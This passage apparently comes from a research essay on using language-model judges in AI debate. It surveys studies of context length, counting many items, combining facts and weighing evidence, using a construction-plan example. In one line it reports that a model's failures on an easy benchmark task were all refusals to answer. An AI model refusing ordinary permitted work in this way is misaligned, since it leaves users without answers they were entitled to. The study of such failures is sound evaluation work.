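Someone training a judge on debates could easily make the same mistake. If dishonest debaters in the training set usually open with their most impressive quotation, the judge may learn to discount opening quotations from honest debaters too. Developers cannot shuffle the turns of a debate, because each reply answers what came before, but they can vary who speaks first and shuffle any separate list of excerpts.

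### Length without added difficulty

The experiments on position keep the amount of text the same. Adding text lengthens the context and usually also adds material that could mislead the model. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of length from that of misleading material. They inserted filler between the facts and the question in short mathematics, general knowledge and programming problems. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word, to check that the models could still find them.

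When essays were added as filler to bring the total length to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited everything perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on the problems was 24.2% lower. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the facts came right before the question. It even fell when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler, which left only the added distance between the facts and the question.

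In one of their examples of this failure, a model was given a problem in which *x*₁ is 100, *x*₂ equals *x*₁ and *x*₃ is *x*₂ + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model repeated these facts and worked out that *x*₂ is 100, then said it could not find *x*₃ because it did not know *x*₂.

Larger models of that generation usually lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics and 1 on multiple-choice questions, and Gemini gained 6.2 points on mathematics. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but that was the only loss above 7 points among the three models at that length. As a remedy, the researchers had the model copy out the relevant text, a step that debaters perform in a debate, and then answer from a new, short prompt containing only the copy and the question. This improved GPT-4o's results on a set of long-text tasks by up to 4%.

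### How much of the source a judge needs

In the experiments so far, models answered questions. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested a model as a judge and varied what they showed it. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find errors in answers that AI assistants had written from source documents. Human annotators had already marked the errors.

The judge found 60.7% of the marked errors when it saw only the answer and 92.3% when it also saw the source. When the researchers buried the source among irrelevant documents, the share fell to 90.3% with two of them, 88.7% with five and 87.3% with ten. They had predicted that ten would remove at least half of the benefit of seeing the source, but about 85% of it remained. Giving the judge only the source for a different answer was much worse than burying the right one. The judge then made 20.9 false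 accusations per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 when it had the right source.

A second experiment, on 166 answers, varied how much of the source the judge saw and in what form. The most relevant part was the three sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source.

| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False accusations per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
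| The most relevant 11% | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| The source without that 11% | 87.0% | nearly three times as many |
| The whole source, with numbered sentences and a citation for every accusation | 92.2% | 2.88 |

The judge kept 98% of its success at finding errors when it saw only the most relevant 11%. This supports judging from excerpts, but less strongly given the third row, where the judge still found 87.0% of the errors without the most relevant sentences. It probably marks any claim it can't find support for as an error, which is correct whenever the claim is wrong. The relevant sentences mattered more for clearing true claims. In the construction plan, the defender therefore needs room to quote too. If the objector says that a task has no owner and the judge never sees the line that names one, a judge of this kind will tend to side with the objector.

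Numbering the sentences and requiring citations reduced false accusations by about a seventh, but also lowered the share of errors found by half a point. A debate can copy this by numbering the excerpts and requiring the judge to cite them in its verdict. In that experiment, Kumar and colleagues reduced false accusations most by telling the judge in advance which kinds of error counted.

The judge's accuracy on a task about summaries of long documents fell from 70.0% to 66.5% when it first restated the source in its own words, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. Du and colleagues' models had copied the text exactly, so a judge is probably better off keeping the excerpts word for word.

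Even a correct summary can mislead a judge. On a set of news summaries, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when given the article, and 70% when also given a human-written summary. It seems to have treated whatever that summary left out as false. On questions with a single right answer, though, a reference answer helped. A debater who summarises the plan could cause the same error without writing anything untrue.

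A better model did not make up for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on whether a document supported a claim. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it, where guessing gives 50%.

In another experiment, models revised their responses based on faults reported by a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling the models to revise raised it to 87%. Debate trains systems on a judge's verdicts, so training could go wrong in a similar way if the judge never receives the decisive excerpts.

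The results on burying and trimming the source each come from a single run with one judge model. Another model decided whether each accusation matched a marked error, and the second experiment had only 33 error-free answers for counting false accusations. An automatic procedure chose the relevant sentences, whereas debaters choose excerpts that support their case.

Position and length pose little problem for a judge who sees only short excerpts. A dozen 250-character quotations total 3,000 characters, or less than 1,000 tokens, and the debaters' arguments might add a few thousand more. If a large model misses the crane objection in a text this short, where page 187 falls in the transcript is unlikely to be the reason. The need to use several passages at once is a more likely explanation.

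Giving the judge the whole 400-page plan would bring back the length problem, because at 500 tokens a page it comes to 200,000 tokens, more than any of these experiments used. But a judge with only excerpts cannot check whether the equipment list on page 305 is complete. A reasonable compromise would be to show the judge the excerpts first, and a full page only when the debaters dispute what that page contains.

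## How does a language model's accuracy fall as the pieces to combine multiply?

A language model that correctly judges each cost estimate in the construction plan separately can still miscount how many are low. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, measured how quickly such errors appear. They gave sixteen models eight tasks that required a simple judgement about each item in a list and then a total, such as the number of texts that express a positive opinion, the count of odd numbers, or the sum of the answers to arithmetic problems.

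The researchers gave the models up to 2,500 items per task, one at a time, and kept only the items that every model got right, so that no item was hard in itself. They then drew lists of 2 to 2,000 items from those they had kept. A run succeeded only if the total was exactly right.

Accuracy fell slightly at roughly 20 to 100 items. On every task except arithmetic, the average success rate stayed above 60% for lists of fewer than 50 items. All the models did noticeably worse above 200 items, and at 2,000 every model succeeded less than 20% of the time. GPT-5 had the highest average over all list lengths, 81.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest, 37.7%.

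A debate with a dozen quotations is in the range where models lost little accuracy, though they sometimes made mistakes with as few as two items. A judge that reads the whole plan to count the tasks that lack an owner must check 1,024 items. At 1,000 items, no model succeeded more than 40% of the time.

Exact scoring accounts for part of the collapse. Suppose a model misjudges one item in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of judging every item correctly is 90% for a list of 100, 37% for a list of 1,000 and 14% for a list of 2,000. In a debate, a total that is off by one is usually good enough, since a plan with 340 unowned tasks is about as bad as one with 341. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may make models look more fragile than they are when an approximate answer would do.

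So the size of the errors matters, and it varied widely. In a second version of the tasks, the models had to write down a label for every item before giving the total. When they mislabelled anything, Gemini 2.5 Flash mislabelled 5.5 items on average and Grok 4 Fast mislabelled 117.3. Six errors among the plan's 1,024 tasks would hardly matter. If 117 errors all went the same way, a judge could conclude that 22% or 45% of the tasks have no owner, instead of the correct 33%.

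The labels also let the researchers separate misread items from faulty totals. In some runs every label was right and the total was still wrong. Beyond 100 items, runs with both kinds of mistake became much more common and made up about 25% to 45% of the failures. Very long lists also caused formatting errors that kept the researchers' software from extracting an answer.

Models rarely warned that a list was too long for them. In 171 of 4,620 runs, a model left out some of the items, almost always on lists of 500 or more. The model suggested working in batches in only 27 of those runs. GPT-5 Nano indicated difficulty most often, in 19 of its 28 incomplete runs. A judge that behaved like most of these models would rule on part of the plan without mentioning the rest, whereas Bowman hoped that debate would fail gracefully.

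### More items, or only more text?

The length of the text does not seem to have caused the errors on lists of 1,000 items. Chen and colleagues padded each item with irrelevant sentences such as "The grass is green", which raised the average item length from about 136 tokens to 326. With the number of items unchanged, the success rate stayed broadly the same, and placing the padding before, after or inside the item made little difference. Shuffling the items also had little effect, so the position effect does not explain the collapse.

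They also added lists made of the longest or shortest items available, and measured how success correlated with the number of items and with total length. The correlation was −0.61 for the number of items and −0.37 for total length, where −1 means that success always falls as the factor rises and 0 means no relationship. Much of the correlation with length arises because longer lists contain more items. Among lists with the same number of items, the correlation between length and success was between −0.05 and 0.12, and was never statistically significant.

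To save money, the researchers left the four most expensive models out of these checks, and they did not test extremely long texts. Du and colleagues found that padding alone could lower accuracy, usually more in a small model than in large ones. Length may therefore matter more for a weak judge, or for a text much longer than those tested.

Another way to separate the factors is to keep the length fixed and increase the number of items. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) did this with lists of random words, in which a model had to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. With the length fixed at 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 succeeded 92% of the time when the list had about 26,000 words, but only 10% of the time when it had 60,000 shorter words.

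These results suggest that, in a text prepared for a model judge, cutting the number of things to check helps more than cutting words. An objector adds little to the judge's work by quoting two full sentences about the crane instead of two clipped phrases, but adds a good deal by including twenty more low estimates.

### Relations, complete searches and near misses

The crane objection involves only four facts, far fewer than the lists the models failed on contained, but the judge has to compare them with one another. PredicateLongBench, Jain and Velingker's benchmark, shows how much harder comparison can be. In its easiest task, the model looks for five consecutive words that each have a required property, such as containing certain letters, so it can check each word separately. In the alphabetical task, it has to compare each word with the next.

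The table shows how often six models succeeded on 100 lists of about 128,000 tokens. Opus, GPT and Gemini were using high reasoning effort.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax 2.7 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find five words that each have a property | 87% | 95% | 93% | 76% | 50% | 45% |
| Find all such runs of five | 99% | 93% | 59% | 73% | 30% | 43% |
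| Find all such runs, among near misses | 7% | 5% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Find five words in alphabetical order | 97% | 62% | 43% | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Find the longest alphabetical run | 23% | 12% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Find five words in order, with near misses scattered | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Find five words in order, with near misses grouped around them | 98% | 70% | 64% | 2% | 10% | 0% |

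Five of the six models did much worse when they had to compare neighbouring words than when they could check words one at a time. The sixth, Opus 4.6, scored 87% on the easiest task, but this understates its ability because all its failures there were refusals to answer. Its rise to 99% when asked to find all such runs is therefore not a real gain.

When the models had to find every correct run, each list still contained only one, so the right answer was the same as before. But confirming it meant ruling out everything else in the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 34 points and MiniMax 2.7 lost 20, while the others lost very little. Finding the longest alphabetical run was much harder, because the model had to keep track of the longest run so far while it searched the rest.

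Near misses lowered accuracy the most. Adding eight runs, each in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair, cut Opus 4.6's score from 97% to 1%. When Jain and Velingker moved the same eight runs next to the correct one, the model scored 98%. They suspect that the cluster stands out from the rest of the list, so the model can go straight to it and compare the candidates.

A real construction plan contains many near misses, such as machines that leave shortly after the last job that needs them and materials that arrive just in time. A model judge that searched all 400 pages for a scheduling conflict could easily miss the one about the crane. If an objector quotes the four relevant pages together, the judge's task becomes closer to the grouped task, where the strongest models did well. The defender's nearby quotations may then reduce the judge's accuracy less than the same material would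 if it were scattered through the plan.

These scores depend partly on how much the models could write. Most runs had a limit of 16,000 output tokens, and running out was the main cause of failure. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the alphabetical task rose from 62% to 92%. A higher limit also improved scores on the harder versions, but they stayed below those on the basic task. A developer who limits a judge's output to save money may therefore get wrong verdicts on relational flaws.

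### One fact, two facts and whole documents

Strong models can usually join two facts when nothing nearby resembles them. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid two related facts among thousands of unrelated ones and asked a question that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length up to a million characters, which is probably longer than a 400-page plan.

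In a harder test, the researchers hid the facts in text from books and also asked the models to cite every line that supported the answer. The main line stated a fact about a character, such as that Stuart is vegan, and another line gave the information needed to connect that fact to the question. Some models reliably cited both lines, but others often cited only one.

| Model | Cited the main line | Cited the connecting line |
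|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |

A missing citation does not prove that the model failed to use the line. The connecting fact agreed with general knowledge, so a model might have supplied it from memory. But in a debate about a plan nobody has seen before, if the judge cites only the crane's departure, the debaters can't tell whether it noticed the steel's arrival. Developers could treat incomplete citations as a reason to ask the judge again. Asking for citations may also improve the answers. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, doing so raised the accuracy of the Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points, though it did not help GPT-OSS-120B.

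The gap between finding and combining also appears with ordinary documents. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models, most of them from 2025, on 1,500 questions about news, laws, code and other natural texts. Leading models averaged above 80 out of 100 on finding and ranking passages, but only 57.7 on grouping and counting, and below 49 on tasks that involve spotting contradictions or keeping track of a long dialogue. The tasks used different scoring rules, so the exact gaps mean little. When a question required the whole document instead of one part, scores fell by 7.3 to 10.8 points, depending on the model.

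Length made little difference to the best model in that comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.5 on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 71.8 on texts of about 256,000. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, tested 33 models on invented business documents whose facts were known in advance, and also found that the models had much more trouble totalling information across documents than extracting it from one.

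Professional work often needs this kind of combination. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes 2,485 questions that experts wrote about real documents from construction, law, medicine and other fields. Of these, 71% need at least two dependent steps, such as using a serial number to choose a diagram and then tracing a wire on it, and 12% need ten or more. The best model reported, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 38.5% of the questions on a single try. About a third of the questions rest mainly on charts, drawings or maps, so combining steps is only one possible reason for the failures.

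### Scores on Oolong

Oolong is a benchmark for computing totals over long texts. Its synthetic part, Oolong-Synth, combines hundreds or thousands of short items, such as questions or news stories, into one text. The model has to answer a question about the whole collection, such as which category is most common, and it must classify the items itself before it can count them.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 44% on fifty of these tasks at 131,000 tokens. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in September, scored 64% on fifty examples of about the same length. The questions differ, so the 20-point gap is only a rough measure of progress. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 59% on another selection, with lengths from 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

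Zhang and colleagues also wrote a version called Oolong-Pairs, in which the model must list all the pairs of entries that satisfy a condition. The texts were a quarter as long, at 32,000 tokens, yet GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong pairs. In much longer texts, GPT-5 almost always found a single hidden phrase.

The paper attributes the difference to how the work grows as the text gets longer. Finding one phrase depends on roughly the same number of relevant facts however long the text is. Counting takes one judgement per item, and comparing pairs takes a number of judgements that grows with the square of the number of items. The plan's 1,024 tasks form 523,776 pairs, so a judge working by itself would have far more to do to find every conflict between tasks than to count the tasks without an owner, even though it would read the same pages.

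### Why the errors mount

Repeated small mistakes are the simplest cause, but they cannot explain a wrong total when the model has labeled every piece correctly. Attention may be part of the difficulty, because it takes a weighted average of the tokens it draws on, and an average does not show how many items went into it.

*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why combining averages correctly requires knowing how many items each one covers. The numbers 0 and 2 have an average of 1, and so does the number 1 alone. Adding a 0 changes the first average to 2/3 and the second to 1/2, so someone who had kept only the original average could not tell which to report.

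Repetition causes a different problem. If an objector quotes the same low estimate twice, an average over the quotations may shift towards it, even though the number of low estimates stays the same. Song and colleagues argue that a single average does not automatically preserve a count. They do not claim that language models cannot count, since a model can represent a count in other ways or write it down.

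A model can combine only a limited number of facts that depend on each other before it writes anything, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers. Suppose the model must find the crane's last week, find the jobs that need a crane, and then compare their dates. Later steps need the results of earlier ones, and all the steps must fit within those layers. In reasoning mode, the model can write "no crane after week 30" and read it back as a new fact.

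The effect of reasoning mode fits this explanation. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored 96% on Jain and Velingker's easiest task, where it could check each word alone, and 2% on the alphabetical task. High reasoning effort barely changed the score on the easiest task but raised the alphabetical score to 62%. Opus 4.6 rose from 25% to 97% on the alphabetical task.

Reasoning also helps with totals. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3 succeeded in 69.4% of runs, compared with 37.9% for the version of the same size without reasoning. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 67.5%, compared with 39.0% for DeepSeek V3. The reasoning models' accuracy still collapsed on the longest lists, as the other models' did. A model that writes out a running total must also copy and update it correctly, hundreds of times in a row.

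### Letting a program do the counting

A computer program counts labels accurately, so the obvious remedy is to have the model read and the program count. Song and colleagues compared counting by the model with counting by a program on Oolong-Synth records. For example, the model might have to choose between "Handle Immediately" and "Continue Monitoring" depending on whether more than 100 different users had reported an error. On 1,200 such tasks, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 both reached 100% accuracy when they wrote a short program and used its result.

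Song and colleagues also tested an aid that needs fewer resources, a compact record kept outside the text and updated with each item. To count different users, a fixed formula assigns each name to one of 2,048 slots and gives it a number that is rarely large. Each slot keeps the largest number it has received, so repeating a name changes nothing. A stream with more different names tends to fill the slots with larger numbers, and the system uses these to estimate how many names there were. To merge records from two parts of a text, the system keeps the larger number in each slot. The record takes two kilobytes, and its typical error is about 2.3%.

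With this record, Qwen answered 92.0% of 174 tasks correctly and Gemma 99.4%. When the models read the full text instead, their best scores were 31.0% and 43.1%, but 80 of the texts exceeded the models' length limit in this experiment and were counted as failures. On the 94 that fit, Qwen scored 96.8% and Gemma 100% with the record, compared with 57.4% and 79.8% using the best method of reading the full text.

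These gains reflect better counting alone, because the dataset supplied correct labels for both the program and the record. A judge of the construction plan would first have to decide which estimates are low, and no counting method can correct a mistake in that step. Even with the exact total, Qwen chose the right action only 93.0% of the time on the full set of 3,969 tasks.

Counting distinct sources instead of quotations is useful even for thirteen cost estimates, which are too few to need a two-kilobyte record to keep track of them. If the judge names the price list or supplier behind each low estimate and a program counts the distinct names, ten estimates that all rest on one expensive price list will count as one source.

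### Letting a program compare the facts

Finding contradictions takes more than computing a total. In one test by Pham and colleagues, a model reads 700 memos containing 2,500 statements and must find the fifteen memos that conflict with the rest. It can only detect a conflict by combining memos. For example, if one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101 and another says her class meets on Monday at nine, a third memo that says the Algebra 101 teacher is teaching it on Friday at two must be wrong. This is close to the crane objection, except that the model isn't told where to look.

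GPT-5.6 Sol took this test and others, either with the full text in its context or through software that let it work on the text in stages. A model got credit on the memo question only for a fully correct answer. Another test required finding the five people out of 160 who met several conditions.

| How GPT-5.6 Sol worked | Totals (Oolong-Synth) | Conflicting memos | People who meet every condition |
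|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full text | 64% | 44% | 58% |
| mini-swe-agent (files and scripts) | 86% | 100% | 42% |
| OpenCode (files and scripts) | 74% | 10% | 56% |
| Recursive calls on parts of the text | 78% | 92% | 44% |
| ReAct (search by meaning) | 70% | 6% | 32% |

With mini-swe-agent, the model copied the facts into a table and wrote a script that combined them and checked every claim. This cost $0.58 per set of memos, half as much as reading the full text directly. OpenCode offered similar tools, but the model often reread the memos or asked for separate checks of overlapping groups, and usually missed something. Access to a computer is therefore enough only if the judge uses it to build one table of facts and compare them systematically.

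Scripts helped less when the wording varied. To find people who enjoy fruit, a model has to recognize that a "fondness for watermelon" counts but owning a watermelon-scented candle does not. That may be why mini-swe-agent scored 42% on this test, compared with 58% for direct reading.

Some weaker models, of the kind likely to serve as judges, improved much more than others on the memos. With mini-swe-agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 0% to 64% and GLM-5.3 from 0% to 58%, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 14% and Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 0%. A developer would have to test the specific judge with the tools it will use.

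Search by meaning is a poor way to collect facts that matter only together, because it tends to return passages that resemble the question. It may miss the crane's entry in an equipment list, which does not resemble a question about steel. Banerjee and colleagues tested a search system on news questions that each needed two to four facts. The top ten results included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. In a debate, the objector can supply the missing passages, so the judge should not have to depend on search to find them.

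### Splitting the text

If models do well with 20 items and badly with 1,000, a judge could work through a long list in small batches. Chen and colleagues suggest setting batch size by the number of items as well as by length, though they did not test this. The plan's 1,024 tasks would make 52 batches of up to 20. If a model had a 98% chance of getting each batch entirely right, it would have only a 35% chance of getting all 52 right. But the mistakes would probably be few, and a total off by two or three would still be close enough to tell whether a third of the tasks lack an owner.

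Zhang and colleagues let the model decide how to divide the text. Their system stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and tells the model how long the text is and how it begins. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text, and can call another language model on each part inside a loop. The answers go into other variables, so the main model need not hold them all in its context. The main model can then write more code to combine the answers and report the result.

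This method raised GPT-5's score on Oolong from 44% to 56%, with the smaller GPT-5 mini used for the calls on parts. On Oolong-Pairs, the score rose from 0.1 to 58, and to 76 when each call could divide its part and make further calls, up to three levels deep. The average cost of an Oolong question rose from $0.14 to $0.43. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* reports that on the wider selection of Oolong questions, GPT-5 scored 72% as a coding agent and 64% with recursive calls.

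Adding more layers of calls can reduce accuracy. Qwen3-Coder's Oolong score rose from 36% to 48% with one level of calls, but fell to 26% with two and 32% with three, largely because it made programming errors that spread to the calls below. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated some of the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, describes redundant calls, long delays and a surge in generated text. Splitting the text also leaves both original sources of error in place: classifying the parts and merging the results. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that on Oolong-Synth, these errors compound as the text grows.

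A split can also separate facts that belong together. If the crane's departure and the steel's arrival are on pages given to different calls, neither call has enough information to report the conflict. The main model will find it only if it requests dates and equipment from both calls, which requires anticipating that kind of conflict.

Hints about how to divide a problem can make a large difference. In a separate test of long chains of reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved 39% of the problems by itself, 51% with the system of recursive calls, and 66% when Zhang and colleagues added hints to that system. On the mathematics problems, recursive calls cut its score from 26% to 6% without hints but raised it to 32% with hints. An objector who has already found the conflict can give the judge this kind of hint by saying which dates to extract from which pages and which two to compare.

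## Do language models give each piece of evidence its proper weight?

A judge can read and remember all thirteen low cost estimates correctly and still reach the wrong verdict by giving the last one more weight than the first. People make this kind of error when they average evidence or favour whatever came last. Language models make similar errors, and the severity depends largely on whether the model reasons in writing before it answers.

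### One letter at a time

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) uses a simple task in which every piece of evidence deserves the same weight. A model sees one letter per turn of a conversation and must say at the end which of two target letters, such as E and H, appeared more often. The standard sequence has 40 letters, 22 of one and 18 of the other. The researchers fixed the model's reply to "wait" after every letter but the last, so that it always saw the whole sequence. They collected two answers from the same conversation, one immediate and one in reasoning mode.

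A perfect counter needs only one running number, which goes up by one for each E and down by one for each H. To find out how much each letter really mattered, the researchers recorded how strongly the model preferred E to H at the end of each sequence. They called this preference *y* and fitted the equation

*y* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the first letter was E, −1 if it was H and 0 if it was anything else. The other *x* values represent the remaining letters in the same way. The constant *b* is any overall bias towards E. The integration weight *w*₁ is how much a target letter in first place moves the final answer. If sequences that end in E produce a much stronger preference for E than similar sequences that end in H, the last weight is large. A model that counts correctly has the same weight for every position.

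The immediate answers weighted the letters very unequally, with a small peak at the first letter, low weights through most of the sequence and a steep rise at the end. On average across seven models, these answers were about as good as a blind guess. Longer sequences were harder, even though the winning letter led by six in a sequence of 60 and by only two in a sequence of 20.

In reasoning mode, the weights became almost equal and the answers improved at every length, even though the models' attention when they answered still fell mostly on the first and last letters. In the examples that Xue and colleagues examined, the model went back through the letters in order and wrote down counts, then used them in its final answer. The researchers think reasoning builds a count that the model did not have before, but they have not ruled out that the model already had one and didn't use it.

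Every model wrote markedly more reasoning text when there were more letters, and only a little less when the majority was clearer. A judge that weighs excerpts properly by recounting them therefore has to work through every excerpt each time it rules. If it gives a provisional verdict after each of thirteen excerpts and starts again from the first each time, it goes through 91 excerpts in all.

The models' immediate answers got worse over repeated games. The researchers had models play ten games of 20 letters in one conversation and told them after each game whether they were right. Over the ten games, the models gave less probability to the correct answer, became more confident, and gave more weight to the last letter. The feedback may not be the cause, because the conversation was also getting longer. Still, a developer who tells a judge how its earlier verdicts turned out, expecting it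 to improve within the same conversation, could end up with a judge that performs worse and is more confident.

All seven models were small or mid-sized, with at most 12 billion parameters active per token. The strongest models may not have this weakness, but a debate judge is usually weaker than the debaters.

### A game for people and models

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on the same game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. The researchers worked out the best answer available from each player's presses. This let them separate losses due to pressing the wrong buttons from losses due to weighing the results badly.

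People found the biased button in about 61% of games, and a perfect player would find it in 68%. In eight models tested at two levels of reasoning effort, more reasoning cut the loss from weighing results badly by 10.9 percentage points on average, but cut the loss from choosing buttons badly by only 3.0 points. Several models with extended reasoning weighed results at least as well as people, but every model chose buttons less well than people did. This is fairly good news for debate, where the debaters do most of the searching and the judge mainly weighs what they find.

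Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a memory parameter to each player's choices. At zero, every observation keeps its full weight. A positive value gives older observations less weight. At 0.22, for example, each observation counts 20% less than the one after it. A negative value gives the earliest observations the most weight.

Even a fade of that size could decide the debate about the budget. Suppose the objector shows thirteen low estimates, and the defender then shows three that are not low. At the rates used earlier, each low estimate multiplies the odds of underfunding by 1.5, and each of the others divides them by 1.5. If all the estimates are independent and fairly chosen, an ideal judge who starts at 10% should end at 86%, because thirteen minus three leaves ten hints. For a judge with a 20% fade, the defender's three estimates count as 2.44 hints and the objector's thirteen as only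 2.42. These nearly cancel, so this judge ends at about 10%, where it started.

### Sixteen results about a gene

Letters and buttons have known strengths, but a judge must usually work out how much an excerpt proves. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark, EDB-Bio. Each item is a biological hypothesis, such as that the drug encorafenib makes a certain gene more active in one line of stomach cancer cells. The model sees up to sixteen real experimental results that bear on the hypothesis without testing it directly. In this example, the same drug had raised the gene's activity in a line of skin cells and lowered it in a line of lung cells. The model then gives the probability that the direct experiment supports the hypothesis.

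The researchers asked the model for a probability after each additional result so they could measure how much weight it gave that result. They measured this in decibans, the unit Turing used for adding up evidence. If a result moves a model from 30% to 50%, the odds rise from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.33, which is 3.7 decibans. A move from 50% to 70% is also 3.7 decibans. Decibans therefore measure how strongly the model reacted to the result, whatever it believed before.

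Two of the strongest models of the summer of 2026 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but the probabilities they gave were poor. In a random pair of one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 gave the true one the higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. The researchers scored the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis was true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.288. Since half the hypotheses were true, both would have done better by ignoring the evidence and always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

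The models scored badly because their probabilities were too low. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, meaning that hypotheses turned out true more often than the models' probabilities implied. The benchmark's design may partly explain this, because the researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were true. A model would start too low if it treated most claims about a drug and a gene as probably false. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

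### Too low overall, too strong at each step

The same models also overreacted to single results. A model can start with too low a probability and still update too much on each result. Suppose half of a group of hypotheses are true, and each supporting result should double the odds. A model that starts at 10% and multiplies the odds by four each time makes both errors.

| Supporting results seen | Correct probability | Model's probability |
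|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 31% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 89% | 88% |
| 4 | 94% | 97% |

Each of this model's steps is twice as large as it should be in decibans. The model is still underconfident after one or two results, about right by luck after three, and overconfident after four. A judge like this may believe a true objection too little or too much, depending on how many excerpts it has seen.

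To measure overreaction, Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each step with how often the hypotheses turned out true. A slope of 1 means that when a model moves by 5 decibans, the odds that the hypothesis is true are 5 decibans higher. The slope was below 1 for every model they tested. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, so its steps were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89, the best value any model reached after training.

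The true overreaction is probably smaller than measured. A model that writes its probability as text may give a slightly different figure if asked again, and the method counts this random variation as a reaction to the evidence, which pushes the slope down.

A model that takes large steps may still not move far overall, because steps up and steps down cancel. After all sixteen results, Claude Opus 5 had moved towards the truth by an average of only 1.4 decibans, less than the 1.8 decibans that a single low cost estimate is worth.

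### Order, conflict and relevance

Igoe and colleagues tested whether order mattered by placing one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list with nine results that provided little evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, putting the strong result first made no detectable difference. Claude Opus 5 gave it 0.27 decibans less weight when it came first, which would change a belief of 50% to about 48%. Qwen3 gave it 0.69 decibans more weight in first position without reasoning, but only 0.20 decibans more with reasoning.

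These effects are far smaller than those in the letter task. The two studies do not conflict, because the stronger models reasoned at length and saw all the results in one prompt instead of one per turn. For a debate, the two studies suggest giving the judge the full list of excerpts again before the final verdict and letting it reason, as a precaution.

The researchers also showed each model a supporting result, an artificial opposite of it, and then the two together. A consistent model's reaction to the pair equals the sum of its reactions to each result alone. GPT-5.6 Sol missed this sum by 0.26 decibans on average, Claude Opus 5 by 1.55 and Qwen3 without reasoning by 7.54. An error of 7.54 decibans changes the odds by a factor of more than five. With a judge that inconsistent, the verdict on an excerpt and its rebuttal together could be impossible to predict from how the judge treats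 each alone.

The models did not always agree with expert biologists' ranking of the kinds of evidence by relevance. Claude Opus 5 gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effect across all genes, compared with measurements that bore more directly on the hypothesis. All the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way. In the debate about the construction plan, a similar judge might be swayed by a general remark that the builder is careful with money and give too little weight to a low estimate for the item in dispute. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' ranking may be wrong in places.

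### Training a model to state honest probabilities

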